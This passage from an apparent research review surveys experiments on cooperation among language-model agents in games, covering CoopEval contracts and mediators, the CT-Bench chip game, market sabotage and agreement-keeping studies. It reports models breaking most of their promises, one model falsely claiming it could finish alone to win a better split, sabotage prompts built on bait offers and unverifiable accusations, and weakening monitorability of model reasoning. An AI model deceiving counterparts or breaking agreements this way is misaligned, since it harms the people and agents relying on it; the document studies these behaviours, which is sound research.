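In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player gains by claiming one less than the other, which drives both claims down to 2. In the Trust Game, player 2 earns more by keeping the returns, whatever player 1 does, so player 1 has no reason to invest more.

The researchers ran every possible match-up three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. The prompts called the actions "A0" and "A1" to disguise the games, but in one response printed in the paper, Gemini immediately identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma."

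To compare the games, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. With nothing in place to help them cooperate, the models averaged 0.07. Five of the six defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time outside the public goods game, and scored −0.13 because the others took advantage of it. Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning also defected, although earlier studies had linked reasoning to selfish play.

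### How a contract changes the payoffs

A contract in *CoopEval* assigns a whole number to each action. If the number is positive, a player who takes the action collects that many points from the other players. If it is negative, the player pays them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each model proposes a contract.
2. Each model approves as many of the proposals as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles ties.
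3. Each model decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if everyone signs.
4. The models play the game, and the environment makes the payments.

The Prisoner's Dilemma in these experiments has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the contract charges 2 points for defecting, a lone defector pays the cooperator 2 points, while the payments of two defectors cancel out.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
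|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Any charge above 1 point makes cooperating the better choice, because defecting gains exactly 1 point in the original game. A charge of exactly 1 leaves players indifferent.

The Trust Game requires a much larger payment. Player 2 gains 10 points by keeping the returns from the larger investment, so a contract fails if it moves fewer than 10 points from a lone defector to a cooperator.

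A contract can also transfer far more points than necessary. A sample contract printed with the prompts pays 18 points for one action and charges 3 for the other. If cooperation earned the 18 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector would end up with −18 and the cooperator with 21. Players would still have a strong incentive to cooperate, but each would gain a lot if the other defected by mistake.

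The requirement that everyone sign has a theoretical basis. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that payments that players promise unilaterally do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) offers a different solution, in which players commit to payments over several rounds, with a cap on how much they can promise in each. If one player departs from the plan, the others can stop making commitments and play an equilibrium that leaves that player worse off.

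### How a mediator makes delegation safe

The models proposed mediators and voted on them in the same way, but they did not have to sign anything. Each player could delegate to the winning mediator or choose its own action. The mediator played the same action for every player who delegated, and that action could depend only on how many had done so.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

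| Row player's choice | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting and earns more if the other player also delegates, so a selfish player can delegate without risk. This is because the mediator defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If it cooperated then too, delegating would be the same as cooperating unconditionally, and the other player would do better to defect.

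*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) uses a similar example. It also cites a theorem by Monderer and Tennenholtz that every symmetric game has a mediator with which full delegation by the players is an equilibrium and gives the highest possible total payoff.

The right rule is harder to find with three players. A mediator in the public goods game might cooperate whenever at least two players delegate. If two have delegated, the third gets 1.5 points by joining them and 2 by staying out and defecting, so it stays out. To prevent this, the mediator must defect when only two players delegate, so that the third gets only 1 point by staying out. It must do this even though cooperating for the two would raise the group's total from 3 points to 4. Ivanov and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained mediators with reinforcement learning.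 If a mediator learned only to maximise total welfare, agents could refuse to delegate, sometimes to exploit those who did.

### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers all these approaches. Take a Nash equilibrium s* of the base game and a combination of actions a that every player prefers:

u_i(a) > u_i(s*) for every player i.

With a mediator or a contract, the players can then obtain the payoffs of *a* in a subgame perfect equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the strategies are best replies to each other from every point in the game, including points that players reach only after somebody deviates. The theorem also covers repeated play and a form of reputation, if another round is likely enough.

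The proofs rely on a threat to return to s*. With a mediator, for example, every player proposes and approves only the mediator that plays a when everyone delegates and s* otherwise. If any other mediator wins, they all ignore it and play s*. In repeated play, players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. If δ is the chance of another round, permanent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 2/(1 − δ) points, while defecting now earns 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation earns at least as much as defection when δ is 1/2 or more. The experiments used δ = 0.8, so cooperation earns 10 points and defection earns 7.

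The theorem does not guarantee that players will cooperate, because universal defection is still an equilibrium, as it is in open-source games, and here it is subgame perfect. A good contract makes cooperation dominant, but only after everyone has signed. A player who expects another to refuse gains nothing by signing, so all of them may refuse. Mediators have the same weakness, because delegating is no better than defecting if the other player will defect anyway.

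### What the models earned

In the repeated games, models faced the same opponents every round and saw what happened in the last three rounds. In the reputation games, they met new partners each round and saw those partners' recent records. A fuller version also showed the records of those partners' earlier partners. The table shows the paper's average payoffs for each game, converted to the scale from 0 to 1.

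| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
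| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts have the highest average, but their lead over mediators comes almost entirely from the public goods game. In the other three games, the two are within 0.05 of each other. Repetition did best in the Trust Game. It also scored between 0.84 and 0.86 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, level with contracts, when the researchers varied the length of the visible history or the chance of another round. Enforcement therefore wasn't necessary for high cooperation in these two games, the simplest of the four, but it helped much more in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma.

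### The quality of the proposals

Most of the models' proposals would have worked. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made full delegation a Nash equilibrium. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, mostly because GPT-4o designed poor mediators in both, as did Qwen in one and GPT-5.2 in the other.

The proposed contracts made cooperation a dominant choice 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Prisoner's Dilemma figure was lower because Qwen's contracts made cooperation an equilibrium but not dominant. With payments of this form, that happens only when the charge for defecting is exactly 1 point, so Qwen apparently set the charge equal to the gain from defecting. In the Trust Game, Claude's contracts worked 83% of the time and the other models' only 50–67%, probably because the payment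 has to be much larger in that game.

Voting made up for many of the bad proposals. If two models each wrote a workable proposal 80% of the time, and their errors were independent, at least one proposal would be workable 96% of the time. In most settings, at least one proposal won approval from every player 70–90% of the time. Once a contract had won, all players signed it at an even higher rate.

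### Why the results differed so much

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the difference may lie in how easily a model can work out what to do. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator the model only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, the model has to interpret a history, guess what it implies about the partner, and consider how future partners will interpret its own move.

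The models' behaviour under reputation fits this explanation. They mentioned uncertainty about other players in their reasoning 58% of the time, far more than in the other conditions. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. A longer record of past partners made cooperation less common, although in theory it helps players tell a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection. Cooperation also tended to fall when future rounds became more likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

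Contracts did much better than mediators in the public goods game, and a likely reason is that they tolerate mistakes better. Legibility doesn't explain the difference. If all three players sign a good contract and one defects anyway, the other two still do best by cooperating. The group then earns 4 points, compared with 3 for mutual defection and 4.5 for full cooperation, so it keeps two-thirds of the possible gain. If one player defects instead of delegating to a good mediator, the mediator defects for the other two, and the group earns only 3 points.

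Such mistakes were common among the weaker models. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. In some cases GPT-4o correctly worked out that delegating was the dominant choice but still chose a mixture of actions to "stay unpredictable". At least one of these two models appears in about 56% of all pairs and about 70% of groups of three. GPT-4o averaged 0.24 with mediators and 0.45 with contracts, while Qwen averaged 0.58 and 0.78.

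Under contracts, a group can score well while one member loses heavily. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have received if everyone had cooperated. The payments only move points between players, so Qwen must have profited at others' expense. Claude's average has a margin of error of 0.62, which suggests a few matches with very large payments account for much of its loss. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

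The ranking also depends on how the researchers implemented each mechanism. Tewolde warns that the results compare particular versions rather than whole families of them. For example, the models could vote on a mediator or contract but had no way to agree on what counted as a good reputation. *CoopEval* does not yet include open-source games, so it can't show whether readable code would work as well as contracts for the same models.

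### What selection among six models can show

Tewolde and colleagues calculated the scores after selection by running 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics for each game, starting from equal shares of the six models. Without any aid to cooperation, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02, as selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that had often cooperated. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the average rose to between 0.99 and 1.00.

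The scores rose because models that cooperated well with each other displaced those that made mistakes, not because any model learned during the process. For example, Qwen had the highest average payoff in the mixed population under contracts in the public goods game, but it lost its advantage as the mix changed, probably because fewer players were left making mistakes it could profit from.

The result is evidence of stability, since any of the six models could have spread by exploiting the cooperators and none did. But only six models were tested, and two of them are versions of the same Gemini model. None was instructed or trained to look for weaknesses in a contract or mediator. Tewolde says that stronger and more exploitative agents still need to be tested.

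### Markets, banks and hidden effort

Most experiments with institutions for AI agents use matrix games or markets, as *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) points out. One of the market experiments, *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), produced results much less favorable to contracts. In it, 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 produced and bartered goods for 200 rounds. An agent could accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing. The researchers gradually added 16 saboteurs that always did this.

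Honest agents earned 1,556 points each with a mediator, 1,209 when they could only talk and 1,130 with contracts. If both sides delegated a trade, the mediator carried it out. A contract took several steps to propose, review and sign, and a party that broke it paid a fixed fine of 6 points. Agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due, and completed far fewer trades with contracts than without them. The effort of making an agreement hardly mattered in *CoopEval*, where each contract covered a single move and models had to consider one.

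Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so chance may have affected the ranking. When they replaced the scripted saboteurs with language models given a simple sabotage prompt, the honest agents earned 14% more. Ng and Shen think these saboteurs accidentally made trading easier, but the increase could also be random variation. The 14% increase is twice the gap between contracts and talk alone. The mediator's 29% lead over talk is harder to attribute to chance. The most effective sabotage prompt, which combined bait offers with accusations that nobody could check, cut honest agents' earnings under the mediator by 13%.

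In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested three kinds of enforced commitment with seven models and found that the best kind depends on the situation. In simulated bank runs, coalitions that depositors formed themselves raised the bank's survival rate from 23% to 74%. When a borrower needed creditors to postpone repayment, unpaid agreements proposed by the borrower worked better. Paying participants to commit was not the most effective approach overall, and fewer participants committed early when they were paid.

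All the contracts in *CoopEval* also depend on every action being observable to the environment. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) added a hidden choice between high and low effort to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under enforced contracts, self-interested models cooperated 82% of the time, but only about 40% of games ended in the best result for the group. The models kept to the part of the agreement that the environment could check and put less effort into the rest.

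## Contracts that models negotiate for themselves

The contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested assign one number to each action and cover a single move. Agreements between people or companies usually say who will do what over a period of time, and one side often has to deliver before the other. Language models can negotiate such terms in conversation, but someone then has to record and enforce the agreement.

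### Earlier contracts between artificial agents

Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, let reinforcement learners agree to binding transfers of reward under conditions set in advance. They proved that if agents can observe the full state of the game and have a rich enough set of possible contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximizes the agents' total reward. This guarantee is stronger than that of the *CoopEval* theorem, which leaves universal defection as an equilibrium alongside cooperation. They tested the method on one-move games and on simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources.

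Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, had language-model agents make contracts in the video game Minecraft. The agents negotiated in English, and a judge component assessed the contract. In one test, an agent called Gizmo valued each piece of iron at 4 emeralds, and one called Glitch valued each diamond at 5. They quickly agreed that Gizmo would mine all 12 pieces of iron and Glitch all 6 diamonds, then haggled over a payment from Gizmo. Gizmo's first offer of 10 emeralds would have left Gizmo with 38 and Glitch with 40. Glitch failed to subtract the payment from Gizmo's total, concluded that the offer was unfair and asked for 14. They settled on 11, which gave Gizmo 37 and Glitch 41.

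Contracts improved the total result in this test and in a second one, where agents had to keep a river clean so that mushrooms would regrow. In the second test, a contract with fixed roles worked better than one that made the agents swap tasks regularly. Yocum and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

### A board game with coloured chips

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test called CT-Bench. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top-left corner of a 4-by-4 board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. Moving onto a tile uses up one chip of that tile's colour. These two corners are green, and of the other 14 tiles, seven are red and seven are blue. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue chips, and each also has 2 green ones.

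A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so if both players take one that short and each supply half the chips used, they finish with 10 chips and 70 points each. Wyse and colleagues report joint reward as a share of the 140-point maximum.

| Board type | Boards | Who needs help |
|---|---|---|
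| Independent | 20 | Neither player |
| Mutually dependent | 20 | Both, and each needs exactly two chips from the other |
| Asymmetric | 40 | Only Blue, who needs at least one red chip |

The prompts told each model that it was "a selfish agent who only cares about your own score". They also gave it the best routes for both players, so the game tested bargaining more than navigation.

### Promises to pay for a partner's moves

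In the main version of the game, players can't hand over chips directly, but they can promise to supply the chips for some of each other's later moves, for example two red tiles in return for two blue ones. When the partner tries to move onto such a tile, the player who made the promise decides whether to hand over the chip. Each chip a player keeps is worth 5 points, so a selfish player gains by breaking its promise once it needs nothing more from the partner.

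This is a version of the hold-up problem in economics, and some boards make it worse. For example, if both tiles next to the goal are red, Blue needs Red's help until the second-to-last move, when Red may no longer need anything from Blue.

Wyse and colleagues tested six models, each playing against a copy of itself. The models broke 32% of their promises on average, but the rates ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. A promise also counted as broken if the player had run out of the right chips, so not every broken promise was deliberate.

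### Three ways to record an agreement

In the contract conditions, the players first had up to eight turns to negotiate. If they agreed, the contract took one of three forms:

- **Compiled contract:** The players agree tile by tile who will pay for whom. A judge model, Qwen-3-235B, turns the conversation into a structured list, which both players must approve. When a player moves onto a listed tile, the software automatically transfers the chip. If the player who owes the chip doesn't have it, that player's score drops to 0.
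- **Prose contract:** The players negotiate the same kind of terms, but the conversation itself serves as the contract. The judge rereads it each turn and decides whether the proposed move is covered. If it is, the software transfers the chip.
- **Points contract:** The players agree how many points, from 0 to 20, each will pay the other on reaching the goal. The judge records the terms and the software makes the payments at the end. The contract doesn't oblige anyone to pay for a tile, but it can give a player a reason to help.

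The environment enforces all three. A model interprets the prose contract during play, as with Glass's prose strategies, but the contract is an agreement between the two players. Players could still make ordinary promises for tiles that their contract didn't cover.

### One negotiation from offer to enforcement

Wyse and colleagues print a negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1 on a mutually dependent board. Coordinates list the row first and start at 0.

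Red opened by offering to pay for Blue at (1,0) and (2,0) in return for blue chips at (0,1) and (1,0). Blue replied that (1,0) was a blue tile, where a red chip would be useless. It also claimed, falsely, that it could reach the goal alone by a longer route. Neither player can finish alone on such a board, and Blue had just listed two red tiles that it couldn't pay for. Red still accepted the claim and added a green chip to its next offer.

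That offer also contained a mistake, a red chip for the green goal tile. Blue corrected it and pointed out that it still needed a red chip at (3,1). Both players then agreed to these terms:

| Tile | Who pays | For whose move |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1), (2,1) and (3,2) | Blue, with blue chips | Red |
| (2,0) and (3,1) | Red, with red chips | Blue |
| (3,3), the goal | Red, with a green chip | Blue |

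The judge then turns this into a list of six entries for the players to approve. If they approve it and both take the routes they discussed, the software takes a red chip from Red when Blue moves onto (2,0), and Red cannot refuse. By the end, each player has used three chips on its own moves and three on the other's. Both finish with 70 points, which gives them the highest possible combined score.

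Blue already had a green chip for the goal, so the one it got from Red amounted to a payment of 5 points. Without it, Red would have finished with 75 points and Blue with 65, so Blue's false claim helped it get an even split. If Blue hadn't noticed the missing chip at (3,1), the software would have enforced a contract that left Blue short of the goal.

### What the contracts changed

The table shows average joint reward over all 80 boards.

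| Model | Promises broken without a contract | No contract | Compiled | Prose | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
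| Average reported | 32% | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Compiled contracts raised the average from 0.77 to 0.89, but almost all of the gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models. Haiku and Maverick had little room for improvement. Scout had more room but didn't improve either.

On mutually dependent boards, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a compiled contract and 46% with a prose contract. Players with compiled contracts also made 38% fewer ordinary promises, since they could rely on the contract for important tiles.

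A second version of the game supports the idea that the gain came from enforcing later moves. Players swapped chips on the spot, so neither had to trust the other to hand over chips later. Average joint reward was 0.81 without a contract and 0.84 with a compiled one, a much smaller difference than in the main version.

### Who benefits when only one player needs help

On asymmetric boards, compiled contracts raised Blue's average reward by 68%. Red's reward didn't change significantly, even though Red could finish alone and had the stronger bargaining position.

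The scoring helps explain this. Suppose Red can reach the goal alone in six moves, for 70 points, while Blue needs one red chip. If each pays for one of the other's moves, both finish with 70. Blue gains 70 points from the trade and Red gains nothing. For Red to gain, Blue must pay for at least two of Red's moves, and Red must choose a route that crosses two blue tiles. Red would then get 75 points and Blue 65.

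Models rarely found such deals. In 49% of compiled contracts on asymmetric boards, each player paid for the same number of tiles. Both players beat the score they could have achieved alone on only 6% of these boards with compiled contracts, and on none without a contract. Wyse and colleagues suggest the models had trouble planning a new route and negotiating a contract at the same time.

Points contracts make it easier for an agent to demand points in return for help. In another printed negotiation, one copy of GPT-4.1 (Blue) needed a single red chip from the other (Red). Red asked for 20 points, Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18. If Red's own route takes six moves, Red loses 5 points by supplying the chip for Blue's tile and gains 18 from Blue. Red then finishes with 83 points and Blue with 57, and both do better than they would alone.

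Red bargained harder when it could see how much Blue depended on it. In a test with GPT-4.1, Red secured a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions, chips and best routes during the negotiation, and 5.1 when they couldn't. However, points contracts hardly raised total reward. They give Red a reason to help, but the help still depends on ordinary promises, which the players may not make or keep.

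### Why prose contracts did worse

The prose contracts were about as generous as the other kind, with both covering about 2.6 tiles per game on mutually dependent boards. The players needed four chips from each other in total, so they usually had to arrange more help during play.

Under prose contracts, models proposed 1.4 further deals per game and accepted 0.7, compared with 3.0 and 1.4 under compiled contracts. When models declined to make a deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time with prose contracts and 74% with compiled ones. Wyse and colleagues conclude that prose contracts made models rely too much on an agreement that wasn't sufficient.

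They don't explain why prose would have this effect. A short list of tiles may make a gap easy to spot, while a long conversation full of rejected offers may leave the impression that everything is settled. The approval step may also have helped, since it gave players of the compiled version a second look at the final terms. Overall, players accepted 80% of compiled contracts and 87% of prose ones. The experiment changed the format and the approval step together, so it can't separate their effects. Asking players to approve a short prose summary would separate them.

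Errors by the judge seem to be a minor factor. It wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves, each time confusing a tile with a nearby one. Checking approved moves can't reveal cases where the judge refused a move that the contract covered. But such refusals probably weren't common, because players didn't use fewer tiles under prose contracts than under compiled ones.

The effect of an enforced prose contract also differed sharply between models. On mutually dependent boards, Haiku players kept their promises without a contract and scored a perfect 70 points each, but they scored only 39.1 with one. Qwen-3-30B players, who broke nearly all their promises, scored 5.8 without a contract and 42.5 with one.

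### Pairing reliable and unreliable models

Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku and with Qwen-3-30B on the mutually dependent boards. Each cell shows the two players' average points, starting with the first mover's.

| First mover and second mover | No contract | Compiled | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 / 60.5 | 60.0 / 60.0 | 54.8 / 42.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0 / 70.5 | 60.8 / 59.0 | 44.5 / 29.2 |
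| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 / 8.0 | 54.0 / 47.2 | 22.8 / 20.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5 / 3.2 | 65.2 / 48.5 | 53.0 / 25.8 |

When Qwen moved first without a contract, it kept 6 of 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen often used GPT-4.1's chips to reach the goal and left GPT-4.1 stranded. A compiled contract more than doubled their combined score.

Haiku kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1, and compiled contracts lowered the pair's combined score by about 10 points in one order and 14 in the other. An agent that knew in advance which kind of partner it had would do best to insist on a contract with Qwen and rely on promises with Haiku.

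### How far to trust the comparison

Each model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once per condition, so the results for mutually dependent boards rest on 20 games per model, too few to rank similar models. Wyse and colleagues ran every board five times with GPT-4.1. The contract types ranked the same, but the share of games in which both players finished changed by 10 percentage points for prose contracts and about 3 for compiled ones. The advantage of compiled contracts over prose looks reliable, but its exact size is less certain.

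The enforcement in CT-Bench is also unusually reliable. The software tracks every move and always collects a chip that is owed if the player has it. The judge is a neutral model that nobody tried to mislead, although one of the players is the same model, Qwen-3-235B. Players also know the board in advance, so they can list every tile that matters. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that compiled contracts may do worse where players can't foresee every outcome.

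Huang and colleagues found that enforcing a contract can leave agents worse off. In a fishing game, groups of agents negotiated rules for a shared pond. A coding agent turned some of these agreements into enforced Python programs, while others stayed as prose that the agents knew nobody would enforce. When the fish grew back at a fixed rate, the enforced programs lowered the group's total gain by about 28 points compared with having no contract, while the unenforced prose raised it by about 32. The agents had set catch limits far below what the pond could sustain, and the programs made everyone obey them. In rounds where the program in force was provably inefficient, the agents renegotiated only 12% of the time.

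In the same researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden effort, how much enforcement helped depended on the agents' instructions. The table shows the share of games that reached the best result for the group, averaged over five models.

| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced prose | Enforced code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| No such instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |

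A written agreement was enough without enforcement when models were not told to be selfish. The prompts in CT-Bench told every model to be selfish, which probably made enforcement look more necessary than it would be for models with ordinary instructions. Huang and colleagues did not measure how faithfully the code matched the prose, though they say models seemed good at translating prose into code.

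### Newer models and written agreements that nobody enforces

The models in CT-Bench date from 2025. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash on a longer agreement. A customer and a caterer negotiated a schedule of payments and deliveries in prose, then carried it out over 11 weeks. Nothing enforced the agreement, so it was a written form of cheap talk. The prompts told the models to maximise their own payoff.

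When prices and supplies were predictable, the models negotiated efficient agreements. In one of the two settings with the most uncertainty, only three of the nine pairings reached agreements that on average benefited both sides. None of the agreements specified what should happen if, for example, a delivery fell short. When the researchers prompted the models to include such clauses, they did, but the clauses hardly made the agreements more complete or easier to fulfil.

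To measure how well models kept agreements, the researchers gave them ready-made ones and paired them with a scripted partner that complied as long as they did. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the agreement in 90% of games as the customer, usually by withholding the last payment. This was easy because the last payment came after the last delivery, when the caterer could no longer respond. Breaking agreements helped it earn 366 points on average, compared with 344 for a scripted customer that kept its word unless the caterer broke the agreement first.

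As caterers, the models broke between 16% and 42% of agreements with a compliant customer. They broke agreements that were easy to fulfil about as often as hard ones. Newer models are therefore not necessarily more trustworthy partners when told to maximise their payoff. Telling them not to break an agreement first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced the rate to between 3% and 13%, but often lowered their earnings substantially.

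## What the experiments share and how far they apply to more capable systems

Researchers have given language models access to each other's policies and commitments in very different ways. The table compares eight of the main experiments. A "yes" in the last column means that the same models also played without the information or agreement the experiment studied.

| Experiment | What each agent could see | What held agents to it | Models | Pairings | Comparison without access |
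|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | The opponent's code | The environment ran the programs | Kimi-K2 | Self-play, often with different instructions | No |
| Lin and colleagues | The opponent's code, while writing a reply | The environment ran the programs | o4-mini | Self-play | No |
| Glass | The opponent's strategy in prose | The judge's decision was the move | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge of nine documents | Every pair of documents | No |
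| Kundu and colleagues | A similarity score | Nothing | Nine models | A counterpart described in the prompt; mixed pairs in one test | Yes |
| Long and Teplica | The counterpart's supposed identity | Nothing | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 235B | Mixed pairs, then groups of copies | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues, *When Agents Lie* | Announcements and past actions | Nothing | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick | Self-play and mixed groups | No |
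| Tewolde and colleagues | A mediator's rule or a contract's terms | The environment | Six models | Every match-up | Yes |
| Wyse and colleagues | A contract's terms | The environment, with a judge model | Six models | Mostly self-play | Yes |

None of the three experiments with readable strategies also tested hidden strategies. Rahmani and colleagues and Yang and colleagues compared play with and without the opponent's code, but in competitive games, where players had nothing to gain by cooperating. So it is unclear how much of the cooperation in open-source games between language models comes from reading code. The evidence on contracts and mediators is better, because researchers ran the same games without them.

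Applying these results to more capable systems requires assuming that the code or commitments agents can read determine what other agents do, and that something holds those agents to them. It also requires assuming that greater ability doesn't mainly help deceivers, that agents have the goals their prompts gave them, and that results for pairs hold for larger groups.

### Readable code and unreadable networks

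In an open-source game, the environment runs the program a player submits, so anyone who reads the program reads the player's whole policy. A language model that chooses its own moves has no equivalent text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, its prompt and usually some random sampling. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe such a policy as a black box, and see this as a reason to have models submit code that others can inspect and test.

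A company could easily publish its agent's prompt, but the same prompt can produce opposite behaviour in different models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) gave 25 models the same descriptions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games. In rounds after an opponent had cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

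A counterpart might learn more from a model's written reasoning, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that many properties that help overseers catch misbehaving models are weakening.

A model's weights determine its policy, together with the prompt and the sampling, and in theory agents that respond to each other's weights could cooperate. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with lists of numbers, such as a network's weights. Each player's chance of cooperating can depend on both lists, and each player adjusts its own list to earn more. For symmetric two-player, two-action games, the paper derives how strongly the players' behaviour must be linked before this selfish adjustment leads towards cooperation. For the neural networks it studies, the condition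 depends on how much a change in one player's weights affects the other player's action, compared with the effect on the player's own action.

A short calculation with Tewolde and colleagues' payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 shows why this ratio matters. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. If p_i and p_j are the two players' chances of cooperating, player i's average payoff is

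1 − p_i + 2p_j.

If a small change to player i's weights raises p_i by a and p_j by b, player i gains 2b − a, so the change benefits player i only if b is more than half of a. When player j can't respond to the weights, b is zero and player i does better by becoming less cooperative.

None of the experiments in the table tested whether language models can respond to each other's weights. Weights are much harder to read than code, but Duclaux and colleagues expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, to help, perhaps by identifying features that other agents could use to predict the network's behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about each other. In either case, an agent could still deviate without being detected in anything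 the other agents had no way to check.

Having a model submit a short program avoids this problem only for the decisions the program controls. A purchasing agent could let a readable program set its prices, for example, while the model still decided whether to report a faulty delivery honestly. The results for code therefore apply best to narrow decisions that are easy to write as a program.

### Who would enforce the commitments

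In every experiment with binding code or contracts, the researchers' software enforced them. It ran the programs as submitted or made the agreed transfers, and the players could not interfere with it.

Agents outside the laboratory would need guarantees that the code they read is the code that will run and that its output will take effect. Critch and colleagues assume that each institution can see the other's "true operating procedures". A trading platform could provide both guarantees by hosting the programs and settling the payments itself. Two agents that run on different companies' servers and meet on the open internet would have neither guarantee.

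Hammond and colleagues name the inability to commit credibly to peaceful agreements as a major cause of costly conflict. They think advanced AI systems may be able to make new kinds of credible commitment, but they describe many existing results as theoretical and the practical infrastructure as an important open problem. They also consider the law on AI agents' contractual obligations underdeveloped. Without enforcement, an agent that publishes a program is only promising to follow it, and models vary greatly in how well they keep promises.

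Enforcement can also do harm. Hammond and colleagues point out that an agent can use commitments to make threats as well as to defend against them. An agent could submit a program that defects unless its opponent accepts a much smaller share of the gains, and reliable enforcement would make that threat credible.

More capable agents would still need a trusted enforcer, and it might be harder to build because it would have to withstand agents that are good at finding flaws in software. None of these experiments tested an enforcer against such agents.

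### Better readers and better deceivers

More capable models will probably read honest code more accurately, but this alone would change little. The best models' SPARC scores are already well above the accuracy that readers need to resist plain defectors. Disguised defectors would remain a threat because, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, increasing readers' accuracy from 88% to 99% would only raise the share of readers that such a defector has to fool from about 47% to 50%.

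The more important question is whether disguised defectors will fool readers more or less often as models improve. Skills that help a reader find a hidden defection also help a writer hide one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments with code-writing agents can't show whether readers or writers gain more, because copies of the same model wrote and read all the code.

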